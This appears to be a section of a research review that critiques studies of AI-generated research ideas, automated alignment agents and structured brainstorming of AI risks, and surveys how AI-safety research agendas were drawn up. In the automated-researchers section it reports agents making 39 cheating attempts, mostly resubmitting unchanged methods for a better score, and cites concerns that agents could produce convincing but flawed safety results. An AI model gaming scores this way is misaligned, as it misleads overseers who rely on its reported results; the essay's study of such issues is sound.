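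Nobody had yet tried the ideas, however. In a 2025 follow-up, *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, 43 researchers carried out 24 of the model's ideas and 19 of the experts', spending an average of 103 hours on each. They then wrote short papers, which a new set of reviewers scored.

| Average score (1 to 10) | Experts' ideas, as proposals | Experts' ideas, after testing | Model's ideas, as proposals | Model's ideas, after testing |
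|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.91 | 4.90 | 5.78 | 4.73 |
| Excitement | 4.40 | 4.48 | 5.65 | 3.90 |
| Overall | 4.60 | 3.97 | 5.38 | 3.41 |

The model's ideas scored higher than the experts' ideas on every measure as proposals, but lower on every measure, including effectiveness, after testing. Their scores fell significantly more than those of the experts' ideas. The reversal isn't statistically significant when each idea counts once, so the study doesn't show that the experts' ideas were better.

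Reviewers of the proposals often assumed that a method would work, or said that their score depended on whether it did. Reviewers of the finished projects could see the results, and also noticed missing comparisons, high computing costs and poor choices of measurement. Some of the model's plans were impractical. One was to have native speakers of several languages rate the outputs, which a reviewer of the proposal praised as a possible major contribution. The researcher who carried out the project used an automatic judge instead, to save time and money, and a later reviewer marked the project down for it. Human evaluation was replaced in this way for six of the model's 24 ideas and none of the experts', but the gap remained when those six were excluded.

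Choosing from a large pool may have added to the problem, although the study didn't test this. The top-scoring idea out of 200 should score about 2.75 standard deviations above average, but if scores have a correlation of only 0.3 with real quality, its real quality should be only about 0.82 standard deviations above average. This gap tends to grow as a model generates more proposals. An expert who submits one proposal has usually chosen it from a much smaller pool.

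Claude 3.5 Sonnet is now an old model, and both studies covered only projects about prompting methods. In *Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas*, Chen, Zhao and Cohan (2026) examined nine newer models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4-mini. They took 11,683 published papers in machine learning and natural science and identified four to eight earlier papers that had probably inspired each. They then gave each model the titles and abstracts of the earlier papers and had it propose a new idea.

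Between 47% and 64% of the models' ideas started from a supposed need to connect separate lines of work, compared with 12% of the ideas in the published papers. The models also proposed combining or unifying existing methods in 23% to 39% of their ideas, compared with 5% for people. Individual ideas could still look good. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 2.60 out of 3 on an automatic rating of how precisely an idea identifies the problem holding a field back, and the published papers scored 2.56. The researchers could see the narrowness only by looking at thousands of ideas together.

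The test may explain part of this gap. The prompt asked models to find gaps across a handful of papers, which encourages them to connect those papers, and the human ideas had already passed peer review. A model, GPT-5.4-mini, also sorted all the ideas into categories, although its labels agreed well with the researchers' own on a sample of 150 papers. A fairer test would give people the same abstracts and instructions. Even so, the difference is large enough to justify checking how many proposals in a model's research agenda simply combine two existing methods.

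### Anthropic's automated researchers

A model that can test its own ideas doesn't need to judge them so well in advance. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) asked agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 to reduce ten known faults in small language models, such as deception, flattery and leaking private information. For each fault, five agents worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. They read the literature, proposed ways to retrain the small model, trained it for about half an hour at a time and checked its scores on several public tests. They were not allowed to copy the behaviour of a stronger model, and a method was disqualified if it clearly damaged the small model's general abilities.

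For comparison, 28 people with at least a year's experience in technical AI safety contributed 30 ideas for seven of the faults. They could spend up to eight hours on each idea but could not test or revise it. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven faults, after an average of 6.4 hours.

Anthropic says it views this "less as a direct comparison" than as evidence for a way of working in which Claude finds promising methods and people refine them. That caution is justified because the agents tried about 150 methods per fault, while people supplied about four. Even if the quality of all the ideas had followed the same bell curve, the best of 150 would beat the best of four by about 1.6 standard deviations on average. The agents could also learn from each result. On three of the seven faults, no human idea both improved the small model and preserved its general abilities,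 and people might have fixed that after a single round of testing.

Anthropic's deception figures could mislead a quick reader because they compare the agents' best methods with the average human proposal. The agents' best methods, averaged over several runs, closed 85% of the gap between the untrained model and a perfect score, while six human researchers' proposals closed 20% on average. Anthropic also says that Claude's best method did 20% better than the best human proposal, which implies that one person's untested idea closed roughly two-thirds of the gap.

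Chen, Wen and Kirchner also tested whether people could help by choosing where the agents began. They started 30 runs from a human idea and let the agents choose their own direction in another 30, and the two sets did about equally well. This doesn't show that human ideas are useless, because all the agents had read the same published research and drew on it heavily. For example, 98% of their methods for reducing flattery built on one known technique. Agents that started from a human idea could also abandon it after a fair trial.

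Variety mattered less here than in the earlier Anthropic experiment. Giving five agents five different human ideas to start from did not improve results, and agents that explored more widely did not score higher. In two extra runs, the researchers accepted only methods that another model rated as sufficiently novel. On a separate test that simulates conversations designed to provoke bad behaviour, the resulting method reduced power-seeking much more than the usual method did, but reduced flattery less. A team that needs one working method can have all its agents pursue the same approach, but a team listing risks needs to cover many different ones.

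The agents' success also depended on having a score to improve. A benchmark makes generating many ideas useful again, because testing 150 ideas largely removes the need to guess which is best. Scores are still noisy, so the highest of 150 will be partly luck. The researchers caught 39 attempts at cheating, and in 26 of them an agent resubmitted an unchanged method to try to get a better score.

*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) warns that much alignment research has no such score. When work is hard for people to check, agents could produce convincing results with errors that neither people nor other agents notice, and a developer could wrongly conclude that its next model is safe. Chen, Wen and Kirchner acknowledge that some faults have no benchmark because they are new or were too minor in weaker models for anyone to measure, so agents have nothing to optimise. The twelve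 specialists are looking for dangers of this kind, and they would have to describe one before anyone could build a test for it.

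## Experiments on brainstorming AI risks

Most experiments on idea generation have asked people for ideas about unemployment, new products or university courses. A few have asked about the risks of AI products, which is closer to the twelve specialists' task.

*Farsight* (Wang, Kulkarni and colleagues, 2024) describes an early aid for people who build AI applications by writing instructions for a language model. The tool shows them news reports of related AI incidents and suggests possible uses, affected people and harms, which they can edit. The researchers first interviewed ten Google employees. Three of the four with expertise in responsible AI usually thought about harms while writing instructions, but none of the six without it did. After using the tool in a later test, 42 people were better at identifying harms without it. Such reminders probably help most when people would otherwise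 not think about harm, so the specialists have less to gain from them.

Farsight is a tool for individuals. Govers and colleagues searched two large computing databases for work up to July 2025 and found eight AI tools for this kind of assessment, all for people working alone. Teams could use card games and workshop formats, but few researchers had tested them, and the designers of one set of cards had called for experiments on how well structured approaches work. Govers and colleagues ran such an experiment with the Futures Wheel and Empathy Mapping.

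### The Futures Wheel and Empathy Mapping

Govers and colleagues started with 30 methods that governments, the United Nations and companies use to think about the future. They dropped those that were too narrow or didn't suit a product, which left six, including the Delphi method. They chose the Futures Wheel and Empathy Mapping because companies already sell risk assessment software based on them, and because the two complement each other. Teams use the wheel to work outward from a product to society, and the map to concentrate on one person.

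In their version of the Futures Wheel, a team works through five steps:

1. The team writes a development in the centre, such as "most hospitals let AI agents set drug doses".
2. Members ask what would happen next, and put an answer in the first ring if everyone finds it plausible.
3. They ask the same question about each item in the first ring to fill the second, and about each item in the second to fill the third.
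4. They mark every item as good, bad or neutral, and add related benefits and risks.
5. They propose a way to reduce each risk.

Three chains from the hospital example might look like this:

| First ring | Second ring | Third ring |
|---|---|---|
| Nurses stop checking doses by hand | New nurses never learn to spot a wrong dose | When the agent fails, too few people can take over |
| Hospitals employ fewer pharmacists | Fewer people notice and report dosing errors | Developers train the next agent on records full of uncorrected errors |
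| Most hospitals buy from one supplier | Attackers concentrate on that supplier | One stolen password endangers patients in hundreds of hospitals |

A group asked only to list the risks of such an agent would probably start with wrong doses. With the wheel, the group has to keep going until it reaches harms to the whole health system.

Filling in a whole wheel takes a long time. If every item leads to three more, the rings hold 3, 9 and 27 items, 39 in total. The workshops lasted an hour and 45 minutes, including a tutorial and the search for solutions, so teams could follow only some of the chains. Teams using the wheel listed 33 risks in the first ring, 50 in the second and 28 in the third for a chatbot, and 14, 14 and 6 for a medical system. Teams looking for distant consequences may do better to pick a few promising chains early and follow them to the end.

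Distant consequences are also less likely if they depend on every earlier step. If each of three steps has a 50% chance, given the ones before it, the chance that all three happen is 12.5%. Raters gave the medical system's third-ring risks an average of 2.72 out of 5 for plausibility, compared with 3.79 for first-ring risks. An unlikely chain can still deserve attention if it ends in a disaster, but the team should write down every step so that others can judge each one.

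Requiring everyone to agree can remove good ideas. Suppose each member of a team of five has a 10% chance of finding a certain idea implausible. If they judge independently, the idea is accepted 59% of the time. A more unusual idea that each member has a 30% chance of rejecting is accepted only 17% of the time. If all twelve specialists had to agree, the figures would be 28% and about 1%. For a list of risks, it would be safer to keep any idea that two people find plausible.

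For Empathy Mapping, Govers and colleagues had each team choose two people, one the members found easy to relate to and one they didn't. The team filled in a map for each person, from what the person sees to what they feel. It then marked the entries as good, bad or neutral, turned them into benefits and risks, and looked for solutions.

For the hospital agent, the person might be a nurse on a night shift. She sees a recommended dose with a green tick beside it. She says the system is usually right and approves the dose without opening the patient's chart. She hears her manager praise the ward that overrules the agent least often. She thinks she will be blamed if she overrules it and is wrong, and she feels too tired to argue. The entries suggest a specific risk, that hospitals will discourage nurses from overruling the agent by tracking how often they do it.

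The map works less well for harms that no single person would notice. A nurse won't see that hundreds of hospitals depend on one supplier and may never hear about a weakness in the agent's software. A team could also map an attacker or an employee of the supplier, if it thought to include them.

### Structured and free-form teams

The evaluation had ten workshops with 54 participants recruited from universities and companies around Cambridge, Oxford and London. In the first six workshops, teams listed the benefits and risks of a chatbot companion and ways to reduce the risks. For each method, one team had help from an AI tool and another did not. The other four workshops were about a system for monitoring kidney patients and allocating transplants. Govers and colleagues did not test free-form brainstorming in these four because the chatbot results had shown "a clear advantage for structured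 methods over the baseline".

Their main results compare teams with and without AI, so the evidence for this advantage is in an appendix. These are the average ratings of the chatbot risks, with the wheel's three rings combined in proportion to the number of risks in each:

| Measure | Free-form | Futures Wheel | Empathy Mapping |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plausibility (1 to 5) | 3.72 | 3.53 | 4.03 |
| Probability (1 to 7) | 4.63 | 4.45 | 4.98 |
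| Uniqueness (1 to 3) | 1.84 | 1.81 | 2.01 |
| Novelty (1 to 3) | 1.79 | 1.77 | 1.90 |
| Severity (1 to 5) | 3.34 | 3.43 | 3.61 |
| Easy to engage with or apply (1 to 5) | 3.65 | 3.58 | 3.83 |

Only Empathy Mapping had a clear advantage over free-form brainstorming, which scored slightly higher than the Futures Wheel on everything except severity. But raters found the benefits listed in free-form sessions more novel than those from Empathy Mapping (2.12 compared with 1.90). Empathy Mapping's advantage also didn't fully carry over to the medical system, where the risks it produced scored lower than the Futures Wheel's on severity (3.30 compared with 3.85) and novelty (1.66 compared with 1.90), though slightly higher on plausibility.

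The number of risks doesn't settle which method works best. The appendix lists 67 chatbot risks from free-form sessions, 111 from the Futures Wheel and 78 from Empathy Mapping. That makes 256, but the six evaluation workshops produced only 176. The appendix probably also includes ideas from five earlier workshops, which the researchers had used to design the AI tool and which the raters also scored. If so, the counts come from three free-form workshops and four for each structured method. The averages would be about 22 risks per workshop for free-form sessions, 28 for the Futures Wheel and 20 for Empathy Mapping, so Empathy Mapping would rank last instead of free-form brainstorming.

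A more serious problem is that each combination of product, method and AI help had only one team, so a difference between methods could just as easily be a difference between people. If one member of a free-form team had once worked on a chatbot and kept correcting the others' suggestions, the team's ideas would be more plausible, and free-form brainstorming would appear to have caused the improvement.

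The statistical analysis doesn't appear to have allowed for this. Govers and colleagues modelled each rating of an idea using the method and whether the team had AI, and they mention no adjustment for ideas that came from the same team. If *n* ideas come from one team and the correlation between the scores of any two of them is *c*, they carry about as much information on the average as

*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*c*)

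unrelated ideas. With 25 ideas and a correlation of only 0.1, that is about seven. Treating all 25 as unrelated makes chance differences look statistically significant. A better model would give more honest margins of error, but with one team in each combination it still couldn't separate the effect of the method from the effect of the team.

The experiment may have made free-form brainstorming look better than it usually is. Every team saw the rating criteria in advance and knew that its risks had to be specific enough for a developer to act on. In the second half of the session, the free-form teams also grouped their ideas and added more specific ones. Ordinary meetings often include none of these steps, so structure could help more there. For now, Empathy Mapping looks worth trying on a consumer product, but this experiment gives no good reason to expect the Futures Wheel to work better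 than a well-run free-form session.

### Help from an AI tool

Govers and colleagues designed their AI tool with 28 people in the five earlier workshops. An early version, based on GPT-4.1, posted an idea every few minutes. People found this intrusive, and one called it "patronising". The final version helped only when a team asked. It could give a hint of three to five words about a neglected area, develop an idea already on the board, sort the team's notes into groups or look up related incidents.

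These are the numbers of ideas that teams produced with and without the final tool:

| Type of idea | Chatbot, no AI | Chatbot, with AI | Medical, no AI | Medical, with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benefits | 29 | 68 | 27 | 33 |
| Risks | 80 | 96 | 42 | 46 |
| Ways to reduce risks | 54 | 78 | 29 | 59 |
| Total | 163 | 242 | 98 | 138 |

Govers and colleagues report that AI teams produced 48% more ideas about the chatbot, which matches the totals. For the medical system they report 22% more, but the totals of 138 and 98 ideas give 41%. The 22% figure matches the increase in benefits alone (33 compared with 27), so it is probably a mistake in the text.

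Most of the extra ideas from AI teams were benefits or ways to reduce risks, so neither total is the right figure for someone who wants a list of risks. Counting risks alone, AI teams listed only 20% more for the chatbot and 10% more for the medical system. The medical difference was four risks, and the teams with AI had 14 members in total, compared with 11 in the teams without it. That is 3.3 risks per person with AI and 3.8 without. Talking groups don't produce ideas in proportion to their size, so the figures per person may be unfair to the larger teams, but they are no evidence that the tool helped people find more medical risks.

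Raters found the AI teams' chatbot risks more plausible (3.86 vs. 3.56) and more severe (3.56 vs. 3.30), but not significantly more unique or novel. For the medical system, they rated the AI teams' risks more unique and their solutions more effective, but their benefits less unique. Like the comparison of methods, all these comparisons are limited because only three chatbot teams and two medical teams used the final tool.

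The researchers think AI helps most when the team knows enough to build on its suggestions. That would explain the weaker medical results, since neither medical team with AI had a member from health or life sciences. It would be worth testing this directly by giving the same tool to a team of kidney doctors and a team of software developers. If the explanation is right, the twelve specialists should get more from an AI tool on subjects they know well, although they also need it least on those subjects.

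Fewer than a quarter of the AI teams' ideas came directly from the tool. People mostly used it when they were stuck or nearly out of time, and one participant noticed that the team was then less critical of the tool's suggestions. Govers and colleagues also observed that people more often thought of long-term, social risks, while the tool mostly suggested errors the model could make. A team that uses such a tool should therefore leave time to check its suggestions, and shouldn't rely on it to identify harms that build up slowly across society.

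After the chatbot sessions, members of AI teams were less anxious about the product (1.77 out of 5 compared with 2.47), more confident that they could assess its risks (3.80 compared with 3.03) and more willing to use it or recommend it (2.74 compared with 1.97). The researchers count all three changes as improvements, which is debatable because participants may have felt better either because they had found good solutions or because a helpful tool had reassured them. A premortem, by contrast, is supposed to make people less confident in a plan. Organisers who want participants to keep looking for problems should be wary of a procedure that makes them feel comfortable.

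### Simulated panels

In *Agent-Supported Foresight for AI Systemic Risks*, Fröhling, Giaconia and colleagues (2026) had language models fill in the Futures Wheel for four products: a chatbot companion, a talking toy, a "griefbot" that imitates a dead relative, and an imagined app that matches people who want to end their lives with providers of assisted dying.

For each product, six copies of GPT-4.1 mini separately generated three rounds of consequences. The researchers gave each copy a one-word attitude, from "alarmed" to "enthusiastic", because copies without one had produced almost only risks in the final round. The copies then sorted their results into risks and benefits, and another model removed the duplicates. The researchers repeated the process 30 times for each product. Each run produced an average of 27 distinct risks for the toy and 47 for the griefbot.

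The researchers also recruited 42 experts and 42 members of the public to fill in a similar wheel on a website. Everyone worked alone, and 18 people in each group could ask an AI for suggestions. Without AI, the experts came up with 7 to 17 distinct risks per product and the public with 14 to 20. With AI, the experts came up with 23 to 32, about as many as the researchers had chosen from the agents' output for rating.

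The bigger difference was in the share of risks that were systemic, meaning that they spread beyond a product's users. Raters judged 93% of the agents' risks to be systemic. For experts working without AI, the share ranged from 12% for the griefbot to 100% for the assisted dying app, where they had listed only seven risks. People with AI help did not reliably do better, and in one case only 24% of their risks counted as systemic. However, raters considered the experts' risks more likely to happen than the agents'.

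The agents had an advantage on this measure because their instructions for the final round asked for a systemic consequence and defined what that meant. Describing harms in sweeping terms also helped, since very large harms are systemic almost by definition. For example, the agents predicted that chatbot companions would lead to "widespread social unrest and instability", and that griefbots would make the legal and moral frameworks for personal identity collapse. A developer could do much more about a narrower, less systemic risk, such as a griefbot making one widow put off seeking help.

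Fröhling and colleagues interviewed seven senior specialists about the three less mature products, and these specialists were somewhat more critical. They judged about 75% of the agents' risks to be systemic and rejected others as too vague, too general or not really caused by the product. One said that data breaches happen "all the time" and had nothing to do with this product in particular. Another doubted that griefbots could cause social cohesion to collapse. Still, the specialists found the list broad, and several liked not having to start from a blank page.

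They also added 19 risks to the agents' list of 85. One was that a child might tell the toy about abuse and the information would never reach a school or the police. Others were that children might grieve when a company discontinued a toy, that discarded toys might add to electronic waste, and that a grey market might develop in drugs for assisted dying. The list included only part of the agents' output from all their runs, so the agents may have raised some of these risks in the rest.

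The missing electronic waste was part of a broader gap, since all three models the researchers had tried almost entirely ignored environmental effects. New risks and benefits became rare after about 20 runs even though this gap remained.

Comparing the agents with people requires some caution. A panel of 170 experts rated the agents' risks and a different panel of 120 rated the human ones, so part of any difference in ratings could come from the panels. The agents also ran on a small model, chosen partly for its price. GPT-5 produced about 50% more consequences per run but cost roughly 75 times as much. A newer model would probably produce longer lists, though not necessarily more varied ones.

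Fröhling and colleagues conclude that agents should supply a broad range of risks and that people should judge and extend them. That is reasonable advice, and specialists could follow it using another method, but the experiment isn't evidence for the Futures Wheel. All the agents and experts used it, so it's unknown whether either group would have found more risks if simply asked for a list.

### Starting from a list of risks

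Zhou, Bogucka and Quercia (2026), in *Small-world Networks of Agents Brainstorm AI Risks*, used simulated people to list risks of a chatbot companion, giving teams a starting point for their own brainstorming. They began with five roles, such as developer and regulator, and had a language model in each role name others the chatbot would affect, which added roles such as parent and pharmacist. They then connected the roles in a network, so that each simulated person saw only the ideas of certain others before suggesting risks.

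The researchers had the best results with a small-world network, in which most connections are between closely related roles and a few link distant groups. To find unusual risks, they prioritized ideas from roles that connected groups with little other contact. For example, the simulated parent suggested that a child might come to rely on the chatbot so much that it harmed the child's friendships.

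Zhou and colleagues report that this method scored about 1.1 points higher on novelty than asking a single model, and 0.5 points higher than a group of agents without a network, on a five-point scale. These figures are hard to interpret because of how they scored novelty. Experts had already rated 244 risks that people listed in the workshops run by Govers and colleagues. Zhou and colleagues matched the generated risks to these and counted only the matches, so a generated risk that nobody in the workshops had thought of got no score.

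That means the figures can't show that the network found risks people miss, which is what Zhou and colleagues most want to claim. At best, they show that the network reproduced more of the unusual ideas people had already had. Relying too much on a chatbot got the highest possible novelty score, although the researchers acknowledge that earlier work had described this risk. The matching does provide a rough test of coverage. Only 108 of the 244 human risks matched anything the models generated, so anyone who used the models alone would have missed more than half of the risks people identified.

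The second experiment tested whether the generated risks helped people. Forty young people, most of them frequent chatbot users from non-Western backgrounds, worked in 11 teams of three or four. Each team received a report listing chatbot risks and then used the Futures Wheel to find more. Five teams' reports listed risks from the earlier workshops, and the other six teams' reports listed the same number of risks from the simulated network.

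| Average risks per team | Workshop list | Network list |
|---|---|---|
| First ring | 5.2 | 5.2 |
| Second ring | 5.2 | 8.7 |
| Third ring | 5.2 | 7.2 |
| Total | 15.6 | 21.1 |

The teams with the network list found more risks only in the outer rings, where the researchers had hoped to see an effect. But the researchers report no statistical tests or measure of how much the teams varied. With six teams in one group and five in the other, a gap of 5.5 risks would be statistically significant only if the standard deviation among teams was about 4 or less. The standard deviation could easily have been larger if some teams of young people were much more talkative than others.

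Even if the gap is real, the network may not have caused it, because the two lists were also written differently. Many entries on the workshop list were brief or vague, such as "Possibilities of scams" and "Difficulties in legislating effectively". The network list mostly used full sentences describing what would go wrong, such as a chatbot missing signs that a user is in danger. It's easier to ask "what happens next?" about entries like these. A fair test would have someone rewrite both lists in the same style, as Si and colleagues did with research proposals.

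The contents of the lists probably influenced the teams too. Half of the 20 risks on the network list were technical failures, and the teams that read it named an average of 3.5 such risks. The teams that read the workshop list, which began with hackers and data breaches, named no technical failures but slightly more risks to privacy and security. A starting list seems to steer people towards the subjects it covers, so an organiser who uses one should check what it leaves out.

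At least 19 of the 45 practitioners who wrote the workshop list apparently had an AI tool, so it's also misleading to treat the experiment as a contest between people and AI. Zhou and colleagues say the 45 started from a blank slate, but Govers and colleagues describe only 26 people who discussed the chatbot without an AI tool. Every team in the second experiment started with a list, so the results don't show whether having a list is better than having none. It may not be, since the student groups that La Scala and colleagues studied had fewer ideas after seeing an AI's ideas.

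### From chatbots to catastrophic risks

These experiments are less independent than they look. Quercia, of Nokia Bell Labs, helped write all three of the 2026 studies, and two of the other authors worked on more than one of the group's papers about assessing AI risks. The studies share a preferred method, similar rating questions and some of the same data. This is normal for a laboratory, and the group has published an unusual amount of detail, which makes its mistakes easier to find. But if the group's raters tend to prefer a certain style of risk, that preference could appear in every study. Farsight came from a different group, but it didn't compare ways for a team to brainstorm.

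The choice of products also limits the results. Most participants had used a chatbot, and everybody knows something about toys, grief and hospitals, so they could draw on their own experience. Nobody has experienced an AI system escaping its developer's control. Empathy Mapping might lose much of its value for such risks, because the team would have to invent the situation as well as the person's reaction to it. This is a guess, but the Futures Wheel could suit them better, since it leads from familiar events to unfamiliar ones.

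The participants also weren't experts in severe risks. The researchers looked for AI practitioners, experts in the products' fields, or ordinary users, though some participants knew a great deal about AI. Someone who has spent years studying AI-assisted cyberattacks has probably already thought through many of the chains of consequences that a beginner discovers with the wheel. She may gain little from using it in her own field and more from using it in a colleague's.

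The scores are also only raters' opinions. Researchers could instead check the lists against what went wrong, as Gallop did in the torpedo experiment. They would choose a product whose failures are on record but not widely known, give teams only the information available before its release, and count how many of the later failures each team foresaw.

Experiments comparing brainstorming methods would also need many more teams. An experiment needs about 17 teams per method to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of one standard deviation between two methods. Comparing free-form brainstorming, the Futures Wheel and Empathy Mapping would take about 51 teams, or 204 people in teams of four. A university could recruit that many students, but few organisers could bring together that many specialists in catastrophic AI risk.

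A more practical design would have specialists work alone, which also avoids the problem of ideas from one team being related. Each person could write a free-form list of risks for one AI system and use the Futures Wheel for another, with the order and pairing randomized. Differences in knowledge and talkativeness would matter much less because each specialist would use both methods. The researchers could then pool the lists and count the distinct risks each method produced. The twelve specialists could run a small version in one afternoon. Twelve people would be too few to settle the question, but other panels could repeat the exercise and add their results.

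## How research agendas on AI risk have been drawn up

Research agendas on AI risk have come out of workshops, questionnaires, competitions and committee drafts. Their organisers usually published who took part and what they concluded, and sometimes how they reached those conclusions. None of the organisers discussed here compared their procedure with another, so these cases don't show which method works best.

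### Two workshops on malicious use

*The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Brundage, Avin and colleagues, 2018) describes a workshop held in Oxford in February 2017. The 36 participants included specialists in AI safety, cybersecurity, drones and autonomous weapons, and 11 came from two of the organising institutes. On the first day, experts gave talks focused on neglected risks. Small groups then discussed how attackers might use AI and, in another session, how to stop them. On the second day, a smaller group voted on which defences seemed useful and tractable. Brundage, Avin and others wrote a draft and sent it to everyone who had attended and to outside experts.

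The resulting report has four recommendations and a long appendix of research questions. One question is whether makers of AI chips could prevent anyone from copying a trained model unless the original is deleted. The account of the workshop gives no vote counts, so readers can't tell how popular that idea was or which ideas lost. It also doesn't mention any private writing before the discussions.

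The choice of scope also shaped the agenda. Some participants thought the concentration of power in a few organisations was the biggest threat from AI, but Brundage and colleagues had decided to cover only deliberate attacks. That is a reasonable limit for one report, though it means the report is not a ranking of what the participants feared most.

Caldwell and colleagues (2020) kept a better record of how they set priorities in *AI-enabled future crime*. They collected possible crimes from academic papers, news and fiction, then brought together 31 people from universities, companies, the police and government for two days in February 2019. Groups of four to six rated these crimes and could suggest others. The organisers later merged similar entries, such as "drone swarms" and "autonomous attack drones", which left 18.

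Each group wrote the crimes on sticky notes and arranged them on a grid with 16 spaces, in columns of 1, 2, 3, 4, 3, 2 and 1. Only one crime could go at each end, so the groups had to choose. They filled in one grid for each of four qualities: harm to victims (*h*), profit to the criminal (*p*), how achievable the crime is (*a*) and how hard it is to defeat (*d*). After standardising the scores, the researchers calculated each crime's severity as

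min(*a* + *d*, *h* + *p*).

A crime therefore ranks high only if it is both likely to succeed and worth worrying about. Suppose one crime scores 0.5 on each sum, so its severity is 0.5. Another would do enormous damage, with *h* + *p* at 4, but is very hard to carry out, with *a* + *d* at −2. Its severity is −2, so it ranks near the bottom. This formula makes sense for a police force planning the next few years, but it would be a poor one for the twelve specialists, who are looking for catastrophes that may be unlikely.

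The grid also records only the crimes' relative positions, so a group that thought every crime was trivial would fill it in as completely as one that thought every crime was a disaster.

Fake audio and video ranked first in *AI enabled future crime*, according to a summary by Greatrix that gives the number of crimes as 20 instead of 18. The number of groups is unclear. The paper's text mentions six groups and the caption of its ranking chart mentions five, but five groups of at most six couldn't include all 31 people. The groups worked separately, so Caldwell and colleagues could publish how far the groups differed on each crime. The Oxford workshop has no comparable figures.

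### Asking experts by questionnaire

Gruetzemacher, Dorner and colleagues (2020) drew up the research agenda in *Forecasting AI Progress* using a version of the Delphi method that kept the open first round. They invited 32 experts, and 15 took part. The experts answered four open questions, including which research questions and methods deserved priority and which topics were neglected. Four facilitators removed duplicates, grouped the answers and sent them back for comment. Twelve of the experts then scored about 40 questions and 30 methods from 1 to 5 for importance and feasibility.

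The experts worked separately and supplied the ideas themselves, but they scored the list only once. This left out the part of the Delphi method with the best evidence behind it, in which experts see one another's scores and can revise their own.

Experts rated how to evaluate forecasts of AI progress as the most important question, with an average score of 4.62, followed by how to use forecasts to inform decisions, with 4.54. Eight people scored each question, so the order of the two is not meaningful. Some of the methods had only two scores. In Gruetzemacher and colleagues' table, adjusting forecasts by expert judgement scores higher for feasibility (4.6) than literature reviews (4.43), although they write that experts rated literature reviews the most feasible method.

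The five authors acknowledge that much work remained after the scoring. The experts had chosen the agenda's subjects, but a question such as "How do we best evaluate overall AI progress?" isn't a project. The authors wrote the concrete proposals themselves, which make up most of what a new researcher could start on, and filled gaps from their own experience. One proposal was to have doctoral students in AI forecast events that were already on a public forecasting site, and compare the results.

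O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues (2025), in *Expert Survey*, asked many more people about a finished list. They took most of their categories from recent literature, revised them after talking to about 15 experts, and arrived at 105 technical research areas. They invited 515 researchers, including first authors from papers cited as examples of each area, and 53 responded. Respondents rated only the areas they knew. A free-text question asked what was missing, but nobody could vote on the answers.

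Respondents scored each area from 1 to 5 for importance and for tractability. The importance score was how strongly they agreed that solving the area's main problems would significantly reduce the risk of severe harm, defined as more than 100 deaths or $10 billion in damage. The tractability score was how strongly they agreed that an extra $10 million over two years would produce significant progress. O'Brien and colleagues multiplied the two average scores to get a "promise" score.

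| Research area | Importance (raters) | Tractability (raters) | Promise |
|---|---|---|---|
| How abilities emerge as models grow | 5.00 (3) | 4.25 (4) | 21.25 |
| Tests for help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons | 4.67 (3) | 4.33 (3) | 20.22 |
| Tests for deception, scheming, situational awareness and persuasion | 4.75 (4) | 4.25 (4) | 20.19 |
| Oversight and monitoring of AI agents | 4.67 (9) | 4.22 (9) | 19.70 |
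| Tests of hacking ability | 4.50 (4) | 4.25 (4) | 19.13 |

These definitions are much clearer than "most important", and a funder could act on them, but a single extra rating could change the order. If one more person had given the top area a 3 for importance, its promise score would have fallen to 19.13, level with fifth place. The same rating would have lowered the score for monitoring AI agents by only about 0.7 points, because nine people had already rated it. Areas with few raters are also more likely to land at the top or bottom of a ranking by chance. Monitoring is probably the safest choice in the table, although it ranks fourth.

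The two-year limit favours work that produces results quickly, which may partly explain why six of the top ten areas involve better tests of dangerous abilities. Eight other areas, including supply chain security and understanding how models reason internally, scored high on importance but low on tractability. O'Brien and colleagues list these separately for funders with more money and patience. Of the 53 respondents, 52 found at least one area both important and tractable. O'Brien and colleagues see this as a strong signal, but it is unsurprising because most respondents were rating the fields they had chosen to work in.

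In 2023, the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, combined brainstorming with rating for an expert group on the future of AI. Its staff drafted a list from their own research and earlier events. Members then commented on it in their own time, in what the organisers called an asynchronous brainstorming and validation exercise. The final survey had 43 risks, 21 benefits and 67 solutions. Members scored each from 0 to 10 for importance and "actionability", meaning how much a group of like-minded countries could achieve if they had the political will.

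This avoided the problems of group discussion, but members saw a draft before they contributed, which probably kept their suggestions close to it. Some members thought the results had the same weakness, because people favour what they already know. They said this might be why AI safety scored well and risks scored somewhat higher than benefits.

The organisers also calculated how much members disagreed about each item, a figure few agendas report. Members asked them to explore these disagreements and to make clear that an item with low actionability could still be a high priority. But when the staff chose themes for their scenarios, they used only items in the top fifth for importance and the upper half of the scale for actionability. An item rated 9.5 for importance and 4 for actionability would have dropped out, while one rated 8 and 6 could have stayed in. This is a sensible way to find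 something governments can do soon, but it leaves out the problems that most need new ideas.

Rating scales often fail to separate good options from one another. In *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI*, Uuk, Brouwer and colleagues (2024) chose 27 safety measures from the literature and asked 76 experts about them. At least 91% of the experts considered every measure technically feasible, so that question did little to narrow the list. The researchers also asked the experts to pick their preferred combination of up to ten measures, which was more useful because choosing one measure could mean giving up another.

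### Starting from a draft

More than 100 people from 11 countries met in Singapore in April 2025 to agree on priorities for technical research. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) explains that a committee of eight wrote a draft beforehand. The committee drew on the International AI Safety Report, chaired by committee member Yoshua Bengio, and on 13 other sources, including agendas from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Participants commented in writing and in person, and the organisers revised the draft several times.

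A second meeting in May 2026, with participants from 13 countries, led to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026). It followed the same procedure, starting from the 2025 document. The 2025 edition had three main parts, on assessing risks, building safer systems and controlling them after release. The 2026 edition adds a fourth on society's resilience, because growing misuse had shown that prevention wasn't enough. It also has a companion report on managing AI agents and a guide that sorts the priorities by policy area, such as cyberattacks or child safety.

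Resilience already had its own subsection in 2025, in the section on control, so the change in 2026 was mainly one of emphasis. This is to be expected from the procedure, because people who receive a long and competent draft will mostly correct it, add references and ask for more space for their own subject. They are less likely to propose something that would require a different structure.

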